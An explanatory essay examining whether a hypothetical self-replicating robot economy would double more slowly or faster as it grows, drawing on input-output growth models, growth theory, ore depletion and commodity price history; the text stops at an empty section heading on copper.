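# Whether a robot economy's doubling time lengthens as it grows

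## What a robot doubling time is, and what it means for it to lengthen

A robot economy is a set of robots, factories, mines and power plants that can together make more of themselves with little or no human labour. None exists yet. The idea interests economists because labour has always limited how fast industry can expand. A firm that builds a second factory must also find people to staff it. If machines did all the work, including making more machines, an economy could put its output straight back into new capacity, and physical production could compound. Very fast growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion.

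Estimates put the initial doubling time at about a year. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives roughly that figure. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, derives a similar one from US industrial statistics. But the doubling time may change as the economy grows. By the tenth year, it may be longer because miners have used up the best ore and trucks are stuck in traffic. Or it may have fallen to months because a decade of practice has halved the cost of a robot.

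### A system that copies itself

A simple example of a robot economy is an industrial district on an empty coast. Driverless excavators dig iron and copper ore, and trucks carry it to smelters. Machine shops cut the metal into gears, shafts and housings, which a robot plant assembles with motors, sensors and chips. Some of the new robots work in the mine and the smelter, while others pour concrete for a second smelter and machine shop. A power plant supplies the whole district, and some of the steel is used to build the next power plant. The district has doubled once when it has twice as much of everything as it started with.

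Forethought stresses that robots replicate as a whole array of machines in many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single robot in the district copies itself, since an arm that welds truck frames cannot refine copper. Bacteria work in much the same way. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) models a cell as a set of molecular machines that copy themselves and also build everything else the cell needs. In that model, the time to make one copy of one machine does not directly give the cell's doubling time. Likewise, a plant that finishes a robot every minute can belong to an economy that takes a year to double, because that minute doesn't include the time it takes to build another mine.

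Robots are a small part of what has to double. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. In the fastest-growing economy that the tables allow, construction makes up 19.5% of output, machinery 17.1%, robot manufacturing 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

A count of robots can be a misleading guide to the economy's doubling time, especially early on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if investors from the old economy put enough money into robots, the number of robots could grow faster than robots pay for themselves. If the number rises from a thousand to a million using existing mines and power stations, we learn little about how long it takes to double the mines and power stations.

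Growth can also depend on what the system has to buy from outside. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), a plan for self-expanding industry on the Moon, uses *closure* to mean that the system can replicate every part of itself and needs nothing further from Earth. A coastal district that imports its chips lacks closure, so it can keep doubling only while its suppliers can meet its growing demand.

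### Doubling time, growth rate and the exact question

The doubling time is how long the stock of robots and other productive capital, K, takes to double. K's growth rate is the fraction by which it rises per year after subtracting worn-out equipment. When growth is continuous, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. K therefore doubles every year at a growth rate of 0.69 per year, and about every ten years at a rate of 0.07, which would be a boom in any country today.

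In the simplest model that *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews, three numbers set the growth rate: how many machines a machine can build per year, the share of output that owners reinvest, and the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose that a machine produces one machine's worth of output per year, owners reinvest 80% of it, and 10% of machines wear out. Then the growth rate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and K doubles in just under a year. The growth rate doesn't depend on K, so a district a thousand times larger would grow at the same rate, and its doubling time would stay constant as it grew.

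Owners can lengthen the doubling time by spending more on themselves. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. But this choice would slow a small economy as much as a large one. The effect of size is therefore how much the growth rate falls or rises, if at all, with each doubling of K when the reinvested share is held constant.

Binder measures K by physical output rather than dollar value, because prices would shift enormously if machines made everything. If every industry grew at the same rate, the output of any one of them could be used to measure the growth of the whole economy. But industries grow at different rates early in the build-out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery output doubles within months while electricity output takes years. The series uses energy production as the best single proxy for the size of the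 whole economy.

### The scale exponent

A one-line model is enough to compare very different forces:

growth rate = starting growth rate × (K / starting K)^s

The power s is the scale exponent. Each doubling of K multiplies the growth rate by 2^s. Doubling times lengthen if s is negative, stay constant if it is zero, and shrink if it is positive.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied a version of the equation to world population in 1960, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a randomised version to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. (Roodman writes B for the exponent and s for a constant, so his letters need swapping to match the equation here.) His preferred value for the exponent is 0.55, which means that the growth rate rose by about 46% with each doubling of world output. That figure includes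 the effects of twelve thousand years of inventions and a growing population, so it does not estimate what happens when robots copy the same factory again and again.

Roodman also repeats an observation from the 1960 paper that if two populations grow at the same rate, their total grows at that rate too. Doubling times can therefore stay constant without any interaction between the parts. Two such robot districts on separate coasts, with separate mines and no contact, together double as fast as either one alone. For s to differ from zero, the districts must affect each other. They might bid for the same copper or clog the same port, which lowers s, or one might copy a better furnace design from the other, which raises it.

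The times below show how much a small exponent matters over ten doublings, which multiply the stock by 1,024. They are in units of the initial doubling time, and the calculation updates the growth rate once per doubling.

| Scale exponent | Change in growth rate per doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −6.7% | 1.87 | half the initial rate | about 14 |
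| 0 | none | 1 | unchanged | 10 |
| +0.1 | +7.2% | 0.54 | twice the initial rate | about 7.5 |

If the first doubling takes one year, the economy grows a thousandfold in about 14 years when s is −0.1, 10 years when s is 0, and 7.5 years when s is 0.1. (If the rate changes smoothly instead of in steps, the totals for −0.1 and 0.1 are 14.4 and 7.2 initial doubling times.) A negative s means that doubling times lengthen, but how much this matters depends on its size. At −0.1, the lengthening delays the thousandfold economy by only four years. At −0.3, the same ten doublings take about 30 years, and at −1 they take more than a thousand.

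Under this formula, growth with a negative exponent keeps slowing but never stops. A positive exponent makes the stock reach infinity at a definite date, which is physically impossible. For s = +0.1, that date comes after 14.4 initial doubling times. Roodman's fit has world output reaching infinity in a median year of 2047, and he remarks that this conflicts with the laws of physics. A positive exponent can therefore describe growth for a period, but not how that growth ends.

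### Slow starts, delays, ceilings and shortages

Several things can make a robot economy slower than expected without lengthening its doubling time, and arguments about the subject often run them together.

A slow start comes from having the wrong mix of industries. Today's US economy has plenty of shops and offices but few machine-tool makers. In the run of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that prices in robot labour and keeps plants on current hours, electricity output first doubles in 4.3 years, then in 1.9, then in 1.5. The first four years alone would look disappointing, and a curve fitted to all three doublings would give a positive scale exponent. But production methods stay the same throughout, and both results reflect the changing mix of industries.

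A delay makes the doubling time lengthen as the economy grows only if the delay itself gets longer, say because permits pile up. If firms take five years to adopt the technology, the whole growth curve moves five years to the right and keeps its shape. A construction lag slows growth because it applies to every new factory. Machines that enter service today were made from the output of some months ago, when the economy was smaller. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a lag of half a year on all buildings and equipment cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.58 per year, which raises the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.2. Each later doubling also takes 1.2 years. Cells in the bacterial model likewise still grow exponentially with a delay built in.

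A negative s describes gradual lengthening. Each doubling makes the next harder by a few percent or a few tens of percent, and the effect accumulates.

A hard limit can have little effect on growth for a long time and then end it. For example, Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about a hundred trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. A billion robots would use a hundred-thousandth of that power, so the limit would hardly affect their growth.

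Temporary shortages can also slow growth. Buyers of turbines and transformers can wait years for delivery, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes this to the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build the equipment. Binder expects similar shortages across the economy in the opening boom, as investors outbid each other for machinery and construction crews, the prices of physical goods rise, and idle factories restart. Once suppliers have added capacity, growth can return to its earlier rate. A shortage that recurs and worsens with every doubling counts as gradual lengthening instead.

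### Costs at the margin, and two ways for growth to get harder

Suppose a robot plant makes 1,000 robots a month at $30,000 each. To make 100 more, it has to buy motors from a more expensive supplier, so the extra robots cost $41,000 each. That is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The average cost over all 1,100 robots is only $31,000, but anyone planning to expand has to pay the marginal cost. The difference matters for evidence on growth because published industry statistics mostly give averages. The input-output calculations in *The AI Industrial Explosion* start from what the average existing plant uses, but a doubling economy has to build as many new plants as it already has, under whatever conditions then apply.

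Costs can rise with size for two separate reasons. The first is what economists call *diminishing returns*, where adding more of some inputs yields less and less extra output because at least one other input stays fixed. For example, in a factory hall with a fixed floor area and one overhead crane, ten robots might make 100 gearboxes a day, twenty make 160 and thirty make 190, because more of them have to wait for the crane. Building a second hall with its own crane avoids this.

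Now suppose the owner doubles everything, including the halls, cranes, robots and power supply. Output should double, and the cost per gearbox should stay at $100. If the cost instead rises to $104, because parts travel further and schedules are harder to keep, the factory has *diseconomies of scale*, a rise in average cost when all inputs grow together. Adding another crane would not fix this, but splitting the site into two independent factories might, since each would be back at its old size.

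Both remedies have limits for the robot economy as a whole. Machines can make cranes and halls but not land or sunlight, which economists call *fixed factors*, so diminishing returns can reappear at the scale of a continent even if they never appear in any one factory. And two halves of an economy can grow independently only if they share no roads, air or ore market.

### How easily one input replaces another

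A fixed factor may slow growth only a little or eventually stop it, depending on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how readily one input replaces another as their relative price changes.

Suppose a factory spends $10 of every $100 on land and $90 on machines, and the rent of land doubles relative to the price of machines. With an elasticity of 1, the factory uses half as much land per machine, perhaps by stacking its production lines on several floors, and land still takes 10% of costs. With an elasticity of 2, it uses a quarter as much land per machine, and land's share falls to about 5%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only 29% less land per machine, and land's share rises to about 14%. If the relative rent doubles ten times at an elasticity of 0.5, land takes 78% of costs.

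According to Trammell and Korinek, if the elasticity is below one, a fixed factor eventually stops output from growing, and its share of income rises towards 100%. If the elasticity is above one, the fixed factor fades in importance. At exactly one, it is a steady drag on growth. Natural resources now take less than 5% of income. With a 5% share, fixed technology and no depreciation, Trammell and Korinek's formula makes the growth rate of the capital stock vary as K^−0.05, a fall of about 3.4% per doubling. Doubling times would then lengthen mildly, with ten doublings taking nearly 12 initial doubling times instead of 10. They choose a value of one as a middle course between ignoring resource limits and treating them as an absolute cap on output. Much of the disagreement over resources is about whether the true value is below one.

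### Putting different effects on one scale

Ore grades, traffic jams and falling robot prices are measured in different units, but each can change the growth rate, so the later sections convert evidence, where they can, into a change in growth rate per doubling of the stock. Suppose an effect lowers the growth rate from 0.60 to 0.54 per year while K grows eightfold. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the loss is about 3.5% per doubling and the scale exponent is about −0.05. If separate effects each multiply the growth rate, their exponents add. A drag of −0.05 and a gain of +0.10 give a net exponent of +0.05, so doubling times shorten as K grows.

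A serious weakness of the conversion is that many effects are not power laws. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) describes how a growth rate that falls in a straight line as the stock grows produces S-shaped growth. The scale exponent of such a system keeps changing. If the stock starts at 1/1,024 of its ceiling, the first six doublings together take 6.1 initial doubling times, so an observer would report an exponent close to zero. The seventh takes 1.1, the eighth 1.2 and the ninth 1.6, and the tenth never finishes because the stock approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

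Positive exponents fail in the same way. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended their population curve until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) reports that the characteristic growth time of population (one divided by the growth rate) shrank from 2,800 years to 64 before the pattern broke. An exponent's reliability therefore depends on the range of sizes used to estimate it, and a figure from two or three doublings of a mine or a port is little evidence about the tenth doubling of a whole economy.

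## The case that doubling times stay constant or shrink

The case for a constant doubling time rests on copying. If one mine, smelter, power plant and robot factory can together build a second set in a year, two sets should be able to build two more in the next year, and a thousand sets another thousand. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, gives the general argument that doubling every input should double output, because a firm can set up identical copies of processes it already runs. Economists call this *constant returns to scale*, and it makes the scale exponent zero.

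The argument needs four premises:

1. Machines can make or find every input at constant cost. The thousandth copper mine yields metal as cheaply as the first, and the same goes for land, electricity and cooling.
2. Copies do not get in each other's way. A new district does not slow the old one's trucks or foul its water, and a thousand districts need no more management per district than one.
3. Machines can do every task that growth requires. If people still have to do some of the work, their number eventually limits output.
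4. Productivity does not fall as the economy grows. For doubling times to shrink, it has to rise with scale, by enough to outweigh any losses from the first two premises.

Small failures of the first two premises have limited effects. If copper gets slightly more expensive with each doubling, doubling times lengthen slightly, and better machines can make up the loss. A small failure of the third premise matters more in the long run. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is just over four doublings at full speed, after which growth would slow sharply unless someone had automated the last task by then. The fourth premise holds almost automatically while robots build the same factory from the same drawings, so it matters mostly for the claim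 that doubling times shrink.

### Two quick estimates

Constant returns do not determine how long a doubling takes. Forethought estimates this in two ways, both based on today's prices.

One estimate divides the value of an industry's physical capital by the value it adds each year (its sales minus the materials and services it buys). A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. For US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, which implies about two years. The units should be trillions. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion, so manufacturing cannot have only $5.4 billion of it. The slip does not affect the ratio. (Forethought's summary table also prints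 the ratio upside down, though the worked examples have it the right way up.)

Forethought thinks two years is a little optimistic, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and because the ratio ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories can run day and night, and skilled AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year or less, which depends as much on these judgements as on the data.

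The division also leaves out compounding, since it treats new machines as idle until the whole copy is finished. If each machine starts work as soon as it is built, the growth rate before wear is value added divided by capital, or 0.48 per year, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time is about 1.8 years.

Forethought's other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

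A five-month doubling time is too short for the whole economy, because the $100,000 covers only the rent on factories that already exist. If owners usually spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but the number of robots doubles every year, they have to recover that cost from one year's robots, so the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. Building factories in weeks would add another large cost. Forethought finds that these problems ease at a doubling time of around two years, and that cheap AI planning and design could shorten it to about one year. It gives this method less weight than the other.

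A robot's payback time depends on today's wages and can be far shorter than the economy's doubling time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot does $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The economy that builds it still takes about a year to double, because most of what it has to build is not robots.

Forethought is also inconsistent about its result. In its summary, it says robots would initially double about once a year, and both estimates in its appendix are about a year. Yet the appendix ends its discussion of them with "on the order of a few years". The points just before that sentence support a short doubling time, so the longer figure may be left over from an earlier draft. At three years per doubling, a thousandfold expansion takes 30 years, compared with 10 with yearly doublings.

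### The Von Neumann growth rate

Manufacturing cannot grow alone because it buys ore, electricity and freight from industries that need capital of their own. Power companies need a great deal of capital for each dollar of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for this by calculating the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing with given production methods if every industry expands at the same rate and all output is reinvested.

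The calculation uses three tables. Table A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. Table B gives the equipment and buildings that the industry must own per dollar of yearly output. Table D gives the amount of that capital it must replace each year because of wear. If x is the list of all industries' outputs and g is the growth rate, then

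x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Everything the economy makes goes into other products, replaces worn-out capital or adds new capital. The task is to find the mix of industries that maximizes the growth rate g.

For example, a hypothetical economy has two industries, one making materials and the other making machines, and 10% of all machines wear out each year.

| Needed per $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
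|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines owned | $1.50 | $0.50 |

Suppose the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year and uses up $40 of materials doing so. The materials industry has to make $50 of materials a year, because it uses $10 of them itself. It needs $75 of machines and the machine industry needs $50, for a total stock of $125. Each year $12.50 of that stock wears out, so $87.50 of the new machines add to it. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.70 per year (87.5 divided by 125) and doubles in about a year. With any other mix, some machines would stand idle for lack of materials or customers.

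The full model has 398 industries instead of two, and a computer finds the best mix. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result in matrix algebra, guarantees that every industry's output is positive at only one growth rate.

### What the US figures give

The tables describe the US economy of 2017. They record capital for only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries gets the average for its group. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which private accounts omit, raising the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

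He then replaces the workers with computers and robots. Each industry buys computing in proportion to its wage bill, and robots in proportion to the part that pays for physical work. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. The estimate of 130 is much less certain because it depends on the human brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

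Running plants for longer hours makes a large difference because the same capital produces more. "Emergency utilisation" is what US plants could produce with round-the-clock shifts, as in wartime, allowing for maintenance. The table shows how the yearly growth rate changes as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds each cost.

| Costs included so far | Current operation | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
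|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At emergency utilisation, the economy doubles in 0.88 years once owners pay for robots and computing. Adding mining costs and delays lengthens the doubling time to 1.2 years, and it rises to 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output.

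The cost of robots matters more than Binder's article suggests. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate, but in his own series, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 years to 1.5. The economy still grows very fast by any historical standard.

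The consumption figure comes from a Ramsey model, economists' standard way to work out how much a society should save. An imaginary planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The answer depends mainly on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Estimates of this parameter range from about 1 to 2, and at 2 a patient planner reinvests about half of output. Binder expects competition to raise the reinvested share. If two countries start at the same size with a growth rate of 0.80, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output after two years.

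None of these costs grows with the economy. Mining costs, for example, double once and then stay at that level. The table therefore gives no evidence on whether later doublings take longer.

Other rich countries have similar rates. The series repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, using coarser tables with 45 industries. It excludes Ireland, where multinationals book profits from factories elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. Rates in the rest range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54, which is also the US figure. China, the largest manufacturer, is not in the group.

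Small countries have no obvious advantage. The US economy is nearly a hundred times the size of New Zealand's, yet its rate is only 16% lower (0.54 against 0.64). This supports the premise that copies do not interfere with each other, but only weakly, because both countries buy ore, chips and shipping on the same world markets. A worldwide shortage would raise costs in both, so the comparison would not reveal it.

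### Why the first doublings take years

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's US economy lacks that mix, so electricity output in Binder's model takes about four years to double for the first time.

The two-industry economy shows why. If it has the same $125 of machines, but $115 of them are in the materials industry and only $10 in the machine industry, it makes $20 of machines a year instead of $100. The quickest way to correct the imbalance is to put every new machine into the machine industry, which then doubles in a little over four months. Materials output falls slightly during this time because nobody replaces the worn-out machines there. After about a year the mix is right, and both industries grow at 0.70 per year. Materials output takes 2.1 years to double for the first time and one year for each doubling after that.

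In the US model, electricity has the same role as materials. The country already generates a lot of it, so there is little slack to redirect, and power plants need much more capital than machine shops do. To grow over a long enough period, a planner should start by building up machinery, metals and construction, whatever the final product. Economists call this the *turnpike theorem*, because the fastest route between two distant towns usually begins with a drive to the motorway.

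Binder tests several ways to speed up growth. Running every plant at emergency utilisation cuts the first three doubling times of electricity output to 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, because most of this capital either makes goods that people need or, like houses, is of no use in building factories. Saving more stops helping at about 70% of output, because the economy cannot yet make enough machinery for the extra savings to buy.

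The model assumes that automation works well from the first day and that investors act like a single planner. Both assumptions make the transition look faster than it would be. The model also starts from today's economy, although industry would probably have begun shifting towards robots and machinery before full automation.

### Methods designed for machines

Today's factories are suited to expensive workers and cheap borrowing. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and capital expensive, because any machine could instead be used to make more machines. Binder argues that production methods would adapt, making growth considerably faster even without new inventions.

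A robot economy does not need office blocks, payroll departments or cabs on excavators. With build times cut to the fastest that firms have already achieved, Binder's model grows at 0.68 per year. Removing everything that exists only for human workers, the step he is most confident about, raises this to 0.88.

Three other changes are less certain. AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones, which produce about 50% more from the same inputs. Industries could use more robot labour and less heavy equipment. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would grow about a billionfold in that time, and almost all of the machine's work would come when one machine's output hardly mattered. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 per year, or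 a doubling time of six and a half months.

Binder also finds that the free-labour Von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machinery. Output per worker rose, but so did the capital needed for each dollar of output, and only the second affects how fast machines can copy themselves. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment can be better than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of equipment. For 97 products that he can compare across decades, Binder lets the model choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Together with most of the earlier changes, this raises the growth rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 per year. His central range is 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling times of four to eight months.

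The evidence for the upper part of that range is weak. For example, Binder used the language model Claude to estimate the limits on how much cheaper engineers could make each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

The fall since 1947 counts against the view that growth itself makes machines better at copying themselves. US output grew about ninefold over those seventy years, which would imply a scale exponent of −0.3 or lower if the economy's size had caused the fall. But firms were responding to rising wages, not to the size of the economy, so the exponent shouldn't be estimated from this record. The record does show that the machine doubling time can be longer after decades of progress, as economists usually measure it.

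Redesigned methods, like the costs in the table, shift the growth rate whatever the economy's size. If industry adopts them during the first few doublings, each of those doublings will be shorter than the one before, and then the shortening will stop.

### Support from growth theory

Standard growth theory explains why automation could make such a difference. In a textbook model, capital receives about a third of income and labour two thirds. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only 26%, so output per machine falls by 37%. If the country reinvests a constant share of output and its machines wear out slowly, the growth rate of capital also falls by 37% with each doubling, which gives a scale exponent of about −0.67. Rich countries avoid this slowdown mainly through new technology.

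If machines do the work of people, doubling capital also doubles the workforce, so output doubles and the exponent rises to zero. An exponent of zero means a constant growth rate, as in the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek review. A fixed input such as land lowers the exponent back below zero, but only to −0.05 on their assumptions.

Restrepo, an economist writing for a volume on transformative AI, reaches a similar result in a different way. In his model, once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to computing power, and labour's share of income tends towards zero. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, so the model supports the idea that labour would stop limiting growth but doesn't show how quickly the machines themselves could multiply.

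For doubling times to shrink, the economy needs something more, and ideas are the usual candidate. Asterisk gives the example of the chain rule in calculus, which any number of people can use without using it up. An economy that doubles its factories and workers also doubles the number of workers who can do research, and every factory can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. If the discoveries made during each doubling raise output from the same inputs by 10%, the growth rate also rises by about 10% per doubling, and the scale exponent is 0.14.

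In 2023, proponents of explosive growth relied heavily on an argument about feedback between output and ideas. For most of history, they argued, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke when rising incomes stopped leading to more children. Machine workers could restore it, since an economy with more output can build more of them. Forethought expects growth to speed up strongly as the robot stock grows, mainly because of practice in making robots. It guesses that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, a scale exponent between 0.2 and 1.

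### Objections to the calculations

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair criticism of the calculations, which give the maximum speed for an economy that has already automated everything. In a comment on his own series, Binder (as djbinder) says he assumes that engineers have finished developing the AI and the robots, and that the AI needs about as much computing as a human brain.

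Binder argues separately that an explosion is likely, because a country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years, so a ban would have to hold in every country at once. Slow adoption, on this argument, would only postpone the start. These are political claims that input-output tables cannot support, and they concern whether the growth begins rather than whether it slows as the economy gets larger.

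Readers of the series also asked whether an average over a broad industry could hide a bottleneck in semiconductors, since chip-making is slow and intricate. djbinder replies that chips make up a small part of the capital required and that an economy can compensate for long production times by building more plants, though he says he has not investigated the question in detail.

A deeper problem is that the model assumes constant returns, because its tables contain only ratios and it keeps those ratios fixed as the economy grows. Suppose that in the two-industry economy, poorer ore doubles the machines needed per dollar of materials, from $1.50 to $3.00, while the economy grows eightfold. The growth rate then falls from 0.70 to 0.40, which gives a scale exponent of about −0.27. Whether the doubling time changes therefore depends on whether the ratios change, which a table from a single year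 cannot show. Binder acknowledges that his estimate leaves out the savings from producing at greater volume and the rising cost of raw materials.

The best evidence that the ratios are stable is a 1945 forecast by the economist Wassily Leontief, who had developed input-output tables in the 1930s. He used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. But US output did not double in those five years, so the forecast did not test how the ratios behave in an economy many times larger.

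## Depletion of ores and fuels against better extraction

Binder's calculation holds constant the amount of machinery needed to produce a tonne of metal or a barrel of oil. Producers tend to use up the best deposits first, so this amount should rise as a robot economy grows, and the growth rate should fall. For more than a century, better methods have largely made up for worse ore, but those improvements took decades. In an economy that doubles every year, they would have to come within months to offset depletion.

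### Why poorer ore costs more

The grade of an ore is the share of it that is metal. At 0.5%, a typical grade for copper today, a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore, ignoring losses in processing. At 0.25% it takes 400 tonnes, so the mine needs about twice as many trucks, crushers and mills. Smelting costs don't change, because the mine first concentrates the ore to about 30% copper, whatever its original grade.

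*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal. The studies it cites report both smaller and larger effects. Across 34 metals, halving the grade raises energy use over the whole supply chain by only about 50%, because the energy used in smelting depends less on grade. In mining and milling alone, costs more than double, because poorer ore needs finer grinding to free the metal.

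Better technology can offset depletion for a long time. *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices* (Slade, 1982) reports that the average grade of copper ore mined in the United States fell from about 5% in 1900 to 0.7% in the 1970s, yet copper's price after inflation kept falling until about 1940. Huge earth-moving machines made it possible to strip-mine very low-grade ore. Froth flotation, in which bubbles lift the metal-bearing grains out of a slurry of ground rock, made that ore cheap to concentrate. The industry had finished adopting both methods by 1940, and nothing comparable followed. Slade argues that falling grades then became the main influence on cost.

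### What prices have done

If a metal keeps getting harder to extract, its price should rise relative to other goods. The economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse looked for signs of growing scarcity in US data from 1870 to 1957, using both relative prices and the labour and capital used per unit of output. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), they concluded that resources had not become scarcer, according to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (2025).

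Theory had suggested that prices would rise. In 1931, Harold Hotelling pointed out that the owner of a deposit can sell the ore now and invest the money, or leave the ore in the ground and sell it later. Waiting makes sense only if the profit on a tonne (its price minus the cost of extracting it) grows as fast as the invested money would. *Hotelling's rule* is that this profit rises at the rate of interest. If extraction costs are low and steady, the price itself rises exponentially.

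Slade tried to reconcile the theory with the falling prices. In her model, Hotelling's profit raises the price while better technology lowers it. Suppose copper sells for $10,000 a tonne, of which $2,000 is profit, and the interest rate is 5%. The profit grows by $100 in a year, which adds $100 to the price. If technology cuts extraction costs by $150 in the same year, the price falls by $50. Once technology cuts costs by less than $100 a year, the price starts to rise, so over a long period it follows a U-shaped path.

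She fitted curves to the prices of eleven metals and fuels, mostly from the late nineteenth century to 1978, and to an index of minerals. All twelve curves were U-shaped, and the upward bend was statistically significant for every series except lead. By 1978, every price had passed the bottom of its curve.

Later prices mostly did not follow those curves upwards. Jacks (2017), in *From Boom to Bust*, separates long-run trends from shorter cycles in the prices of 40 commodities between 1850 and 2015. Between 1975 and 2015, the trend price fell by 47% for aluminium and 32% for tin, and barely moved for copper. Of the eleven materials Slade studied, only silver, natural gas and petroleum had clearly risen in price. Her data ended five years after the 1973 oil shock, and a U-shaped curve fitted to a temporary peak keeps rising after the peak has passed. Antypas, Koundouri and Kourogenis compared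 her type of curve with one that can turn down again, and the second fitted better for most of the eleven resources they examined.

Hotelling's rule concerns profit rather than price, so this record doesn't refute it. But the record does show that the rule is a poor forecasting tool, since changes in technology and demand have had larger effects than the steady rise in profit. In a robot economy where investors could earn 70% a year by building machines, owners would leave ore in the ground only if they expected their profit per tonne to double about once a year. Most would sell at once, so the rule predicts rapid mining and little warning from prices until a resource is nearly gone.

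Whether commodities as a whole have become more expensive depends on the mix of commodities measured. Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, extends the series to 2023 and finds that an index weighted by the value of production in 1975 rose by 47% from 1950, or about half a percent a year. Energy accounts for much of the rise. In his earlier edition, the trend between 1950 and 2015 rose by 152% for petroleum but only 7% for copper, and it fell by 11% for iron ore. Crops became much cheaper. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2017), using a different and much longer set of series, find that relative commodity prices trended down from 1650 to 2010.

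### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive within ten years. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon won the bet, and the price of the basket fell by 36% after inflation, according to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*.

Simon might have lost the bet in another decade. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated it for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, and Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 contests. He would also have won 59% of the 83 contests that ran for 25 years. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) quotes a count by Paul Kedrosky in which Simon wins eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but four of those starting in the 1990s. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes a review by Our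 World in Data's Hannah Ritchie in which the winner also changes from decade to decade.

Human Progress replies that the price should be measured in hours of work. On that measure, Simon wins 54% of the ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019, and the basket becomes 87% cheaper over the whole period. This is mostly because hourly pay rose about 236-fold, while the basket's dollar price rose 30-fold. A robot economy gets copper in exchange for machines rather than human hours, so prices relative to other goods are the better guide, and those have been roughly flat for metals.

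### Copper at two, five and ten times today's economy

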